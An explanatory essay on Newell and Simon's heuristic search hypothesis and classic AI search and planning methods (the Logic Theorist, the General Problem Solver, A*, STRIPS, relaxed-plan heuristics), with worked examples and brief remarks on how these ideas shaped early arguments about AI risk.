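# The heuristic search hypothesis and its influence on arguments about AI risk

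## What the heuristic search hypothesis claims

The heuristic search hypothesis claims that intelligent systems solve problems by producing candidate solutions, testing them, and using what they know to decide which candidate to try next. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon stated it in 1976 in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, the printed text of the Turing Award lecture they had given the previous October. Since the 1950s they had been writing programs, including the General Problem Solver, that proved theorems and solved puzzles. They recalled that for roughly the first decade of artificial intelligence, studying problem solving was almost the same as studying search.

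### Two hypotheses

The lecture contains two hypotheses, and the second builds on the first. The first concerns what an intelligent system is made of. For Newell and Simon, a symbol is a physical pattern, such as a string of bits in a computer's memory. Symbols combine into larger structures, and a physical symbol system is a machine that creates, modifies, copies and destroys these structures. A structure designates, or stands for, an object if having the structure lets the system affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. Some structures designate processes, which the system can then carry out. Any general-purpose computer comes close to fitting this description.

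Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis reads: "A physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action." By "sufficient" they meant that people could organise any large enough symbol system to show general intelligence. The claim of necessity is bolder. It implies that anything with general intelligence, including a human being, will turn out on analysis to be a symbol system.

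In their heuristic search hypothesis, Newell and Simon proposed that a symbol system solves a problem by "generating and progressively modifying symbol structures until it produces a solution structure".

Newell and Simon presented both hypotheses as empirical generalisations that could be false. They compared them to the germ theory of disease, which leads doctors to look for a particular kind of cause and remains valuable even though many diseases are not caused by germs. On that comparison, one system that solves problems without searching would not refute the heuristic search hypothesis, but a large and important class of such systems would count more heavily against it.

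### Solving an equation by search

On this account, stating a problem means supplying a test for solutions and a generator, the part of the system that proposes candidates. Solving the problem means generating a candidate that passes the test. This definition answers a puzzle from Plato's *Meno*, where Meno asks how anyone can look for a thing without already knowing what it is. A person can know how to recognise a solution without being able to produce one directly. Chess players can all recognise checkmate, for example, but Newell and Simon point out that while there are generators of moves, there are no generators of winning moves. The search ends at the first candidate that passes, which need not be the best one.

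Their worked example is the equation AX + B = CX + D. The test accepts any expression X = E if replacing X with E makes both sides equal. A crude generator would produce numbers one at a time for the test to check. For 5X + 3 = 2X + 12, a program counting up from zero would succeed on its fourth attempt, with X = 3, but it would never reach an answer such as −7 or 2/5.

A better generator works on the equation itself. It compares the current equation with the form it wants, X = something, and removes one difference at a time:

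- The term 2X on the right is unwanted, so it subtracts 2X from both sides: 3X + 3 = 12.
- The 3 on the left is unwanted, so it subtracts 3 from both sides: 3X = 9.
- The coefficient 3 is unwanted, so it divides both sides by 3: X = 3.

The standard vocabulary of search applies to these three lines. Each equation is a state. The state space, which Newell and Simon called the "problem space", consists of all the equations the system could write down, linked by the changes that turn one into another. An operator is one of the permitted changes, such as subtracting the same quantity from both sides. A heuristic is a fallible rule or estimate that the system uses to choose which candidates to examine first, or at all. Here, the heuristic is to pick the operator that removes a visible difference. This rule is never wrong in algebra this simple, but chess programs rank positions with estimates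 that Newell and Simon described as approximate and often wrong.

Two kinds of information guide the search in the example. The first is that every permitted operator leaves the solution unchanged, which is true for all such equations and means the generator skips nearly all possible expressions without losing the right one. The second is the remaining difference between the current expression and the goal, which changes at each step. The generator in effect includes part of the test, so it never produces candidates that would fail that part.

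### How fast a search tree grows

The equation gave the generator only one sensible move at each step. Most problems allow several, so the possibilities form a branching tree. With B choices at each of D steps, the tree has B^D paths. Ten choices at each of ten steps give 10^10 paths, or ten billion, while two choices over the same ten steps give 1,024.

Fast hardware helps less than one might expect. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, reported that IBM's chess computer of that name averaged 126 million positions a second in its longer searches during a 1997 match. At that rate, counting one position per path, it would take about 80 seconds to search the ten billion paths created by ten steps with ten choices each. Five more such steps would increase the time to three months. With two choices at each step, fifteen steps create only 32,768 paths, which the same machine would search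 in a fraction of a millisecond. Researchers call this rapid growth in the number of paths the combinatorial explosion. It is severe in chess. Marsland (1991), in *Computer Chess and Search*, gave an average of about 35 legal moves per position, so there are about 1.8 billion sequences of three moves by each side.

Newell and Simon derived the need for heuristics from this arithmetic and the premise that real systems, human or machine, have little computing power relative to the situations they face. They considered a machine that could expand every branch of an exponentially growing search tree in parallel at a constant rate, but explicitly excluded it from their subject. The hypothesis therefore describes what limited systems must do and makes no prediction about unlimited ones.

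### Intelligence as a way of avoiding search

Newell and Simon held that the amount of search a system does is no measure of its intelligence, so summarizing their hypothesis as "intelligence is search" leaves out most of their argument. A problem is hard because solving it without knowledge would take a great deal of search. A system that knows enough goes almost straight to the goal and searches only where its knowledge runs out. Chess programs of the day grew trees of a million branches or more, while grandmasters seldom explored more than a hundred and played far better. When resources are scarce, they wrote, intelligence lies in "making wise choices of what to do next".

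Such choices are possible only if the problem has some structure. If the solutions were scattered at random among the candidates, no system could do better than any other except by luck. The system has to detect a pattern in where the solutions lie, and the generator has to behave differently because of it. Newell and Simon therefore wanted the generator itself to be selective, so that it never produces poor candidates and the system doesn't spend time rejecting them. They admitted that this usually slows the explosion of candidates without stopping it.

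They also described ways to avoid much of the search, such as recognition. A chess master sees a familiar arrangement of pieces and recalls a suitable move along with it. In the lecture, they estimated that master-level play might need something like 50,000 stored patterns. This estimate is rough. Gobet recounts in *Chunks* that Simon and his colleague Kevin Gilmartin reached it through computer simulation and mathematical extrapolation, and that their range ran from 10,000 to 100,000.

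Another way to reduce search is to change the representation. If two diagonally opposite corners are cut off a chessboard, 62 squares remain, and the problem is whether 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, can cover them exactly. Trying every arrangement would take what Newell and Simon called heavenly patience. But opposite corners have the same colour, so the board now has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Since every domino covers one square of each colour, no exact covering exists, and the proof requires no search through arrangements. Newell and Simon conceded that finding this representation might itself require a search through possible representations. Nobody yet understood how a program would conduct such a search.

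### The forecast about brute force in chess

Newell and Simon made one testable forecast when they doubted that fast machines would play good chess by brute force, that is, by examining enormous numbers of positions with little selectivity. They said nothing in theory ruled out brute force, but experience with large search trees had made it look much less promising than it once had.

Counter-evidence came from the same ACM conference where Newell and Simon received their award. Newborn's *Summary of the ACM Sixth U.S. Computer Chess Championship* reported that the program Chess 4.4 beat all four of its opponents there. David Slate and Larry Atkin, who wrote the program, had once used a generator that picked out a few plausible moves, much as the lecture recommended. In 1973 they rewrote it and, in words quoted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Chess (Program)*, "dumped selective searching in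 favor of full-width searching", which considers every legal move to a given depth. Still, the doubt was reasonable at the time. The wiki's *ACM 1975* records that David Levy, an International Master, played all twelve competing programs at once during the event, winning ten games and drawing two.

Over the next two decades, the programs that searched more deeply pulled ahead. At the 1980 world computer championship, Belle convincingly beat Chaos, one of the last selective programs, in a playoff. Belle used special-purpose hardware to search deeper. Marsland considered this perhaps the best evidence yet that depth more than makes up for an apparent lack of knowledge, and he observed that almost every method reputable AI experts had proposed for chess had failed. In 1997 Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 to 2.5.

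So the forecast was wrong, though the term "brute force" overstates the hardware's role a little. Even full-width programs used a procedure called alpha-beta pruning, which skips moves that provably cannot affect the result. If a program already has a safe move and finds one reply that refutes an alternative, it need not examine the other replies to that alternative. With 35 moves per position and six levels of search, perfect ordering of the moves cuts the 1.8 billion final positions to 35³ + 35³ − 1, or 85,749. Campbell and colleagues also made Deep Blue's search deliberately uneven, typically giving up two levels of full-width depth to follow forcing lines further. Its evaluation function weighed over 8,000 features of a position, and they spent most of the time between the 1996 and 1997 matches on that function because they judged the search good enough. Deep Blue succeeded without following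 the lecture's advice to select a few plausible moves at the outset, but it still used expert knowledge, mostly to score positions.

### Learned recognition

Engineers wrote the rules of all these programs by hand. Newer systems learn, and describing them requires a few terms from machine learning. A neural network is a mathematical function that passes numbers through layers of simple units. Its output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, and a large network has billions of them. Gradient descent is the usual way to set them. The training program measures the network's error on some examples, calculates which small change to each parameter would reduce the error, makes those changes, and repeats this many times. In reinforcement learning, the training signal is a reward for results, such as winning a game, and no one supplies the right answer for each situation. A policy is a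 mapping from situations to actions, or to probabilities over actions, and a policy network is a neural network that computes one. A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict the next fragment of a text and can write by doing so repeatedly.

Learned networks let researchers test recognition in chess on a scale that Newell and Simon could not. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took positions from ten million human games and used Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. They then trained a network of 270 million parameters to predict the resulting 15.3 billion estimates. To play, the network scores each legal move and the program picks the move with the highest score. It looks no further ahead, but it reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, in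 fast games against people on the website Lichess. Memorized positions cannot explain this rating, because almost every game soon reaches positions that are absent from the training data.

The result supports the lecture's idea that recognition can substitute for search, with two qualifications. First, the network learned its skill from Stockfish, which does search, and that search would have taken 8,864 days if run sequentially on one machine. Second, search still adds strength. Ruoss and colleagues' clearest comparison is for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program. Its policy network rated 2292 in their tournament when it played alone, and 2858 with 400 simulated lines of play per move, guided by the program's position estimates. A later Leela network, the subject of *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), plays at grandmaster level from its policy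 alone, but it too learned from games in which the program searched. Stockfish 17, which *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) ranks as the strongest engine, still combines search with a neural network's evaluations.

Early writers on AI risk drew on the idea of problem solving as search to describe a machine that represents possible futures, scores them, and acts to bring about the one with the highest score. In Newell and Simon's account, candidate solutions are tested, and a merely adequate one can pass. Many of the early writers on AI risk replaced this test with maximisation over outcomes, and gave far less weight to the limited processing resources that had made heuristics necessary.

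## How a search is guided: means-ends analysis and A*

Under Newell and Simon's hypothesis, a program must choose sensibly what to try next, and by 1976 AI researchers had two well-developed methods for doing so. Means-ends analysis, which grew out of work on a program that proved theorems, removes the differences between the current state and the goal one at a time. This method solved the equation 5X + 3 = 2X + 12. In A* (pronounced "A star"), the program adds the cost of a partial path so far to an estimate of the cost remaining, and extends the path with the lowest total.

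### The Logic Theorist

Newell, Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw created the Logic Theorist in 1955 and 1956 to prove theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had tried to derive mathematics from logic. According to Moews and Shrager's *Executable Archaeology* (2026), Simon's wife, children and some graduate students carried out the first version's instructions by hand. The first proof by machine came in August 1956, on the JOHNNIAC, a computer at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation.

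The program works backwards from the theorem it has to prove. It first looks for an axiom or earlier theorem that turns into the target once suitable expressions replace its variables. If there is none, it can try detachment. To prove q, it finds a known theorem of the form "p implies q" and takes p as its new problem. It can also try chaining. To prove "p implies r", it finds a known theorem "p implies q" and tries to prove "q implies r", or finds a known theorem "q implies r" and tries to prove "p implies q".

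Theorem 2.55 shows detachment at work. In symbols it is ¬p ⊃ ((p ∨ q) ⊃ q), where ¬ means "not", ∨ means "or" and ⊃ means "implies". The proof takes three steps:

- Theorem 2.53, which comes earlier in the book, is (A ∨ B) ⊃ (¬A ⊃ B).
- Putting p for A, and (p ∨ q) ⊃ q for B, makes its right-hand side identical to the target.
- It remains to prove the left-hand side, p ∨ ((p ∨ q) ⊃ q). This is theorem 2.25, which the program already has.

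A 1963 teaching version of the program found this proof after creating only three subproblems and trying four proofs by substitution. The first two subproblems rewrote the theorem using a definition, and the final proof needed neither.

In May 1956 Newell and Simon expected, based on their hand simulations, that the program would prove the theorems in the second chapter of *Principia*. The following year they and Shaw reported that the JOHNNIAC version had proved 38 of the first 52. Moews and Shrager have since run the 1956 version, probably for the first time on any machine, and it proved 40. It could use every earlier theorem in the book, including those it had failed to prove, and it took up no new subproblems after 50 attempts at substitution. Moews also had to repair the published code. One routine ran forever because it kept replacing a variable with an expression that contained the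 same variable. The 40 proofs therefore come from a corrected program, but the total is close enough to 38 to make the original report credible.

Newell, Shaw and Simon explained that the program could not prove some theorems, such as theorem 2.13, p ∨ ¬¬¬p, with the methods it had. Methods that narrow a search can make a solution easier to find, but they can also make it impossible to find. The program's best-known success, theorem 2.85, comes later in the chapter than the 52 theorems in these tests. The program's proof was shorter and more direct than Whitehead and Russell's, and Russell was delighted when Simon showed it to him.

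### The General Problem Solver

Newell, Shaw and Simon next studied how people prove theorems, and found them using means-ends analysis. They added it to the Logic Theorist and then made it the core of a new program, the General Problem Solver, which they began in 1957. The program repeats a short procedure:

1. Compare the current state with the goal and find a difference.
2. Look up an operator that reduces that kind of difference in a table.
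3. If the operator applies to the current state, apply it and return to step 1.
4. If it does not apply, set a subgoal of reaching a state where it does, and treat the subgoal in the same way.

InstructionalDesign.org's *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* reproduces a record of the program at work from Newell and Simon's 1972 book, *Human Problem Solving*. The program has to turn the expression R · (¬P ⊃ Q) into (Q ∨ P) · R, where the dot means "and".

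It first compares the two expressions and finds that R is on the left in one and on the right in the other. For a difference in order, the table lists a rule that swaps the two sides of an "and" or an "or". Applying it gives (¬P ⊃ Q) · R.

Now the part in brackets has "implies" (⊃) where the goal has "or" (∨). The program picks a rule that converts between "or" and "and", but ¬P ⊃ Q contains neither. It considers a subgoal of producing one, then rejects it as no easier than the goal it serves, since both require getting rid of "implies". Without such a check, the program could go on setting subgoals forever. It then tries a rule that rewrites ¬P ⊃ Q as P ∨ Q, and gets (P ∨ Q) · R. Finally, the swapping rule corrects the order of P and Q, and the program stops because the expression is identical to the goal.

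The one awkward subgoal in that problem did not lead to a solution, but a small version of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle the program could also solve, shows why subgoals are useful. A small disk sits on a large one on the left-hand peg of three, and both have to reach the right-hand peg. The player moves one disk at a time and may never put the large disk on the small one. Suppose the program starts with the large disk. It picks the operator "move the large disk to the right", which does not apply while the small disk is on top. It therefore sets a subgoal of clearing the small disk away, and moves that disk to the middle peg. The large disk can then move to the right-hand peg, and the small disk can follow.

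The first of these moves brings neither disk to its destination, so a program that considered only the final goal would have no basis for choosing it. The order in which the program tackles differences also matters. If it had started with the small disk, it would have moved that disk straight to the right-hand peg, where it would block the large one. The program would then have had to undo that move.

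People decided that order, described the states and operators, and filled in the table that linked differences to operators. The same procedure then worked for both logic and puzzles, which is why Newell, Shaw and Simon could call the program general. But a person who has worked out that the large disk comes first has already solved much of the puzzle. The program could not find a better representation itself, such as counting the coloured squares on the cut-down chessboard instead of trying to arrange the dominoes. A later planner, STRIPS, did not need the table because it compared differences with descriptions of what each action does.

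According to InstructionalDesign.org, the program was limited to "well-defined" problems. Even among these, it struggled with anything much larger than a puzzle, because there were too many possible sequences for the table to guide the search effectively. Newell turned increasingly to the limitations and inflexibilities that kept these early programs from becoming a general theory of the mind, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1997).

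### Best-first search and A*

Best-first search uses numerical scores instead of the kinds of difference that guided the General Problem Solver, such as the wrong order or the wrong connective. The program scores each candidate it has found but not yet explored, explores the one with the best score, scores any new candidates it finds, and repeats. Its performance depends almost entirely on what the score measures.

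According to Wikipedia's article on A*, the algorithm came out of Shakey, a project to build a mobile robot that could plan its own actions. Nils Nilsson first proposed planning the robot's routes with an existing algorithm, Graph Traverser, which scores each place by its estimated distance from the goal but ignores how far the robot must travel to reach that place. Bertram Raphael suggested adding the two distances together, and Peter Hart worked out what conditions the estimate must meet for the method to be reliable.

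They published the result as Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968), *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*. The problem takes the form of a graph, which is a set of points, or nodes, with arrows between them. Each node is a state, and each arrow is an operator with a cost. A* scores every node n with the sum

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the cost of the cheapest path the program has found so far from the start to n, and h(n) is its estimate of the cheapest path from n to the goal. So f(n) estimates the total cost of a path to the goal through n. The algorithm runs as follows:

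1. Mark the start as open, meaning that it is waiting for the program to explore it.
2. Select the open node with the lowest f. If several tie and one is a goal, choose the goal.
3. If the selected node is a goal, stop and trace the path back to the start.
4. Otherwise, mark the node as closed and expand it, which means generating every node that one arrow leads to. Mark the new ones as open and work out their scores. If the program has found a cheaper path to a node it already knew, it records the lower cost, and reopens the node if it was closed. Then return to step 2.

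Hart and colleagues proved that A* finds a lowest-cost path to the goal, if any path exists, as long as h(n) never overestimates the lowest cost of getting from n to the goal. Straight-line distance meets this condition for a journey by road, because no road between two towns can be shorter than the straight line between them.

### A five-town example

Suppose a traveller wants the shortest route from town S to town G, and each possible route passes through B, C or D. All the roads are one-way. The distances are in miles:

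| Town | Road from S | Road to G | Straight line to G (h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 2 | 10 | 9 |
| C | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| D | 5 | 6 | 3 |

The straight-line distance from S to G is 8 miles, so f(S) = 0 + 8 = 8. A* proceeds like this:

| Town selected | f for each open town afterwards |
|---|---|
| S (f = 8) | D: 5 + 3 = 8; C: 4 + 5 = 9; B: 2 + 9 = 11 |
| D (f = 8) | C: 9; B: 11; G: 11 + 0 = 11 |
| C (f = 9) | G: 9 + 0 = 9; B: 11 |
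| G (f = 9) | The program stops |

The program returned the 9-mile route through C. It had already found an 11-mile route to G after expanding D, but it kept searching because C's score of 9 meant that a route through C might be shorter. Graph Traverser's rule of following h alone would have led from S to D to G and returned the 11-mile route.

The general proof follows the same reasoning. Suppose A* is about to select the goal by a path that costs more than the cheapest one. Let n be the first node on the cheapest path that the program has not closed after reaching it at the lowest possible cost. The program has expanded the node just before n, so it has recorded the lowest cost of reaching n, and n must be open. Since h(n) does not exceed the true remaining cost, f(n) is no higher than the cost of the cheapest path. That makes it lower than the goal's current score, so A* must select n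 before the goal. The search also cannot continue forever along endless paths, because Hart and colleagues assume that every arrow costs at least some fixed positive amount, so any path with enough steps costs more than the cheapest path to the goal.

An overestimate can break the guarantee. If h(C) were 8 instead of 5, C would have a score of 12. After the program expanded D, G and B would be tied at 11, and the program would choose G because it is the goal and return the longer route. Underestimates don't break the guarantee. The table puts D only 3 miles from G when the distance by road is 6, and this error led to one unnecessary expansion but didn't change the answer.

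### What the estimate saves

Setting h to 0 everywhere also satisfies the condition, since it never overestimates. The program then has no information about where the goal lies, and simply selects the open town nearest to S by road:

| Town selected | f for each open town afterwards |
|---|---|
| S (f = 0) | B: 2; C: 4; D: 5 |
| B (f = 2) | C: 4; D: 5; G: 12 |
| C (f = 4) | D: 5; G: 9 |
| D (f = 5) | G: 9 |
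| G (f = 9) | The program stops |

It finds the same route but expands four towns instead of three. The extra one is B, which lies in the wrong direction.

The saving is much greater on a larger map. On an unlimited grid of streets with the goal ten blocks due east of the start, A* with h = 0 expands all 181 crossings within nine blocks of the start. Suppose h is instead the number of blocks east or west to the goal plus the number north or south. Every crossing on the direct street between the start and the goal then has f = 10, and every other crossing has f = 12 or more, so A* expands only ten crossings before it reaches the goal.

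Few problems have an estimate that accurate. Still, Hart and colleagues showed that, ties aside, no other algorithm that guarantees a shortest path and has no more information about the problem will expand fewer nodes than A*. This result also requires the estimate to be consistent, meaning that the estimate at one node must not exceed the length of a path to another node plus the estimate there. Straight-line distances are always consistent. Consistency also means that A* never has to reopen a closed node.

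The result covers only the number of expansions, not the work of calculating h. Hart and colleagues pointed out that a cruder estimate can save time overall. If a town is x miles east or west of the goal and y miles north or south, its straight-line distance is √(x² + y²). Using (x + y)/2 instead avoids the square root and still never overestimates, though the program may expand a few more towns. Using x + y often leads to fewer expansions, but A* is then no longer guaranteed to find the shortest route, because a diagonal road can be shorter than x + y. On the street grid, x + y is exact because nobody can travel diagonally.

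### Satisficing and minimising

Hart and colleagues suggested x + y for people content with a route that might not be the shortest. Simon had been thinking about such people since before the Logic Theorist. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) describes the "economic man" of traditional economic theory, who knows a great deal about his surroundings, has stable preferences, and can calculate which available action will best satisfy them. Simon argued that there were serious doubts about this model. He came to believe that people and other organisms generally satisfice, which means they settle for an option that is good enough.

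A person who rents the first flat she finds within her budget and within half an hour of her office is satisficing. To maximise, she would have to find and compare every flat on the market, and some would be gone before she finished. Simon's case rested partly on how much more information and calculation maximising demands. He also thought that theories of learning fitted observed behaviour better than theories of rational choice did, though he admitted that the evidence was scanty.

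The General Problem Solver satisfices. On the logic problem, it stopped at the first sequence of rules that made the current expression identical to the goal, without checking whether a shorter sequence existed. A* is closer to economic man, since it minimises cost, which is the same as maximising a value that falls as cost rises. This takes extra work. In the five-town example, a program told to find any route under 12 miles could have stopped after expanding D, when it had found an 11-mile route. A* also had to expand C to rule out a shorter route. In general, with a consistent estimate, A* must expand every node whose score is below the cost of the cheapest path before it can stop.

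But A* finds the lowest-cost path only among those in its graph, using the costs people have assigned. Hart and colleagues wrote that an investigator must first make sure that "the model is an adequate representation of the problem for his purposes". If the costs are in miles, A* will choose a short road with a heavy toll over a slightly longer free one. If a flood has closed the road from C to G and nobody has updated the graph, A* will still treat the road as open. And if a ferry runs directly from S to G but is missing from the graph, A* will never return that route, even if the ticket is cheap.

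## STRIPS: planning from a description of actions

STRIPS is a program that takes a description of the world, a description of each available action and a goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson wrote it at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), and planning programs still use a version of its format for describing actions. Each action's description lists what the action makes true, so STRIPS can work out which actions are relevant to a goal without a hand-made table like the General Problem Solver's.

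### Shakey

SRI worked on the robot Shakey from 1966 to 1972 (Nilsson, 1984, *Shakey the Robot*). Fikes and Nilsson (1993) recalled in *STRIPS, a retrospective* that it was a cart about the size of a small refrigerator, with a television camera, a range-finder and touch-sensitive feelers. It rolled through a set of rooms and pushed large boxes. The camera shook whenever the robot moved, which gave Shakey its name.

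STRIPS produced the plans, and a second program, PLANEX, carried them out. Each step in a plan ran a ready-made routine. Williams College's *Development of STRIPS for real-world robotics* describes a routine that moved the robot across a room, using A* to find a path and making small corrections on the way.

Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, reported three tasks in a world of four rooms and a corridor. The program took 66 seconds to find a four-action plan for pushing three boxes together, and 123 seconds to find a five-action plan for reaching a place in another room. In the third task, the robot had to turn on a light switch that was too high to reach. STRIPS took 113 seconds to find this plan: go to a box, climb onto it, climb off it, push it to the switch, climb onto it again, and turn on the light. The first climb and the descent are unnecessary, but STRIPS stopped at the first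 plan that worked. The real robot, Shakey, could not carry out this plan because it could neither climb boxes nor turn on switches.

STRIPS spent about four-fifths of its computing time proving theorems. It described the world in logical formulas and first tried to prove that the goal already followed from them. If the proof failed, the unfinished part showed what was missing. The program then looked for an operator that would supply the missing formula and made that operator's preconditions its next subgoal. This is means-ends analysis, with the incomplete proof serving as the difference between the current state and the goal.

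### A robot with two boxes

Later planners simplified the format. A state is now a set of plain facts, and any fact outside the set is false. Suppose a one-armed robot has to move two boxes, A and B, from room 1 to room 2. At the start, four facts are true: the robot is in room 1, A is in room 1, B is in room 1, and the hand is free. The goal consists of two facts, A in room 2 and B in room 2. Three kinds of operator are available:

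| Operator | Preconditions | Add list | Delete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up box x in room r | robot in r; x in r; hand free | holding x | x in r; hand free |
| Put down box x in room r | robot in r; holding x | x in r; hand free | holding x |
| Move from room r to room s | robot in r | robot in s | robot in r |

The planner can apply an operator in any state that contains all its preconditions. To get the next state, it removes the facts on the delete list and inserts those on the add list:

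new state = (old state − delete list) ∪ add list

Picking up A therefore leaves three facts: the robot is in room 1, B is in room 1, and the robot is holding A. The shortest plan has seven actions:

1. Pick up A in room 1.
2. Move to room 2.
3. Put down A in room 2.
4. Move to room 1.
5. Pick up B in room 1.
6. Move to room 2.
7. Put down B in room 2.

No plan can be shorter, because the robot has to pick up each box, carry it across and put it down, and it has to come back once in between.

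### The frame problem

The description of "pick up A" doesn't mention box B, so the planner keeps B in room 1 when it works out the next state. Fikes and Nilsson later used the name "STRIPS assumption" for the rule that an operator changes only what its two lists mention.

Fikes and Nilsson adopted it to get around the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes had described in 1969: how to state in logic everything that an action leaves unchanged. Their colleague Cordell Green had built a planner that relied entirely on theorem proving. Such a planner cannot prove that B is still in place after the robot picks up A unless its formulas imply it. The two-box problem has nine possible facts and ten specific actions, such as "put down B in room 2". The actions' delete and add lists contain 28 changes in all. Listing what stays the same, one fact and one action at a time, would take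 another 62 statements, and the list grows with every new object. General rules can shorten it, but the prover still has to apply them at each step.

By 1993 Fikes and Nilsson considered their solution "vague and flawed", and noted that a satisfactory formal account took many years. Part of the difficulty was that the original program accepted almost any logical formula as part of a state. If a state includes "A and B are in the same room", that formula must be removed when the robot carries A out of the room, even though it is not on any delete list. Fikes and Nilsson handled such cases by recording which basic facts each derived formula depended on. This difficulty doesn't arise when states are sets of plain facts, and the rule for computing the next state is then exact.

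The rule may not hold in the real world. STRIPS also assumed that actions happen instantly and one at a time, and that nothing changes unless the robot changes it.

### A vase in the doorway

If a vase stands in the doorway, where the robot will knock it over, the planner still returns the same seven actions because no operator mentions the vase. The robot breaks it on its first crossing. Adding "vase intact" to the starting state makes no difference, because no delete list contains that fact and so it stays true in every state the planner considers. Adding it to the goal as well does not help, because the seven actions already achieve that goal in the planner's model.

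The planner cannot plan to break the vase, just as it cannot plan to protect it. If the goal were "vase broken", a single trip through the doorway would achieve it, but the planner would report that no plan exists because no add list contains "vase broken".

To protect the vase, a person has to describe how the robot's actions affect it. "Move" needs one version for a clear doorway and another for a blocked one, and the second version deletes "vase intact". The robot also needs operators for picking up the vase and putting it down. If the goal includes "vase intact", the shortest plan has nine actions, starting with two that take the vase out of the way. If the person describes the damage but leaves the vase out of the goal, the seven-action plan is still the shortest that satisfies the goal. Thought experiments about AI risk usually concern this second case, in which the planner predicts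 the damage but the goal doesn't count it.

A mistaken description can also make a planner rely on a step that would fail. In *LeanPlan*, Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026) found such a mistake in a training problem from the 2023 International Planning Competition, in which robots paint floor tiles. The starting state listed one tile as both occupied by a robot and clear, so a planner could send a second robot onto it.

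### How hard planning can be

Even with a perfect description, finding a plan can take far too long. Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, given unlimited time, with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem's description, such as its square or cube. A problem is PSPACE-complete if it belongs to this class and every other problem in the class can be translated into it efficiently. A fast method that worked for every planning problem would therefore solve everything in PSPACE quickly. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

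One half of Bylander's proof shows that planning needs only modest memory, even when the plan is too long to write down. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle with n disks, for example, takes 2^n − 1 moves, so 64 disks take about 18 quintillion. Bylander's procedure never stores the plan. It picks a possible halfway state and checks whether that state can be reached from the start, then whether the goal can be reached from there, splitting each half in the same way. After 64 rounds of halving, a plan of 2^64 steps is reduced to single actions. The computer has to remember only about one halfway state per round at any moment, although trying every possible halfway state would take impractically long.

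The other half of the proof shows that planning is as hard as any problem in PSPACE. Bylander took an idealised computer with limited memory and turned each kind of step it could make into an operator. A plan then exists exactly when the computer's calculation ends in "yes", so a planner that always answered quickly could be used to work out the result of any such calculation quickly.

The result still holds if every operator has at most two preconditions and two effects. Whether it holds with one of each is an open question. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) settles only small cases. For problems with six facts, two weeks of computation showed that the longest plan needed has 39 actions.

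Bylander thought his results were "not encouraging for domain-independent planning", or programs meant to work on any problem in the format, but the results describe the worst case. With 20 boxes instead of two, the robot's world has about 23 million possible states, yet the 79-action plan is obvious to anyone who has seen the seven-action plan for two boxes. Hoffmann and Nebel (2011), in *The FF Planning System*, observed that almost all the standard test problems of the time were similarly simple, and programs could in principle solve them quickly as long as any valid plan was acceptable. To do so, a planner needed a way to use the problems' simple structure without a person pointing it out.

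### Planning as if nothing were ever undone

In the late 1990s, Blai Bonet and Héctor Geffner developed HSP, a planner that derives a heuristic from the operators by ignoring their delete lists. In this relaxed version of a problem, whatever becomes true stays true. When the robot picks up A, its hand remains free, so it can pick up B as well. After moving to room 2, it is in both rooms at once. Five actions are then enough: pick up A, pick up B, move to room 2, put down A, put down B.

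The robot could never carry out this relaxed plan, but the length of the plan is a useful estimate of the distance to the goal. In the starting state the planner has three choices. If the robot picks up either box, the shortest relaxed plan from the resulting state has four actions. If it moves to room 2 empty-handed, the relaxed plan still has five. The planner therefore prefers to pick up a box, although nobody told it that an empty-handed trip would be pointless. Along the real plan, the estimates run as follows:

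| After this action | Actions still needed | Shortest relaxed plan |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 7 | 5 |
| Pick up A | 6 | 4 |
| Move to room 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Put down A | 4 | 3 |
| Move to room 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Pick up B | 2 | 2 |
| Move to room 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Put down B | 0 | 0 |

The estimate is too low at the start because the relaxed robot never has to go back for the second box. The gap widens with more boxes. For n boxes, the real plan has 4n − 1 actions and the relaxed plan has 2n + 1, so with 20 boxes the estimate is 41 actions when the real plan needs 79.

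The shortest relaxed plan is never longer than the shortest real plan, because any real plan also works when nothing is ever deleted. Using its length as the heuristic would therefore preserve A*'s guarantee of an optimal solution. But Bylander's results imply that finding the shortest relaxed plan is intractable in general, so planners use approximations. HSP calculates the cost of each goal fact separately and adds the costs together. Getting A into room 2 takes three relaxed actions (pick up, move, put down), and so does B, for a total of six. This counts the crossing twice, but the robot does have to cross into room 2 twice, so HSP's six is closer to the true seven than the shortest relaxed plan's five.

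When one action serves two goals, adding the goals' separate estimates overstates the distance. In Hoffmann and Nebel's example, two goals each need their own action plus one shared preparatory action. Three actions solve the problem, but HSP estimates four. Their planner FF instead constructs a relaxed plan and counts its actions, which gives three. It first collects everything that one round of actions could make true, then adds what another round could make true, and continues until all the goals appear. It then works backwards from the goals, picking an action for each fact it needs. This is fast, but the relaxed plan it finds is not always the shortest, so FF's estimates can also be too high.

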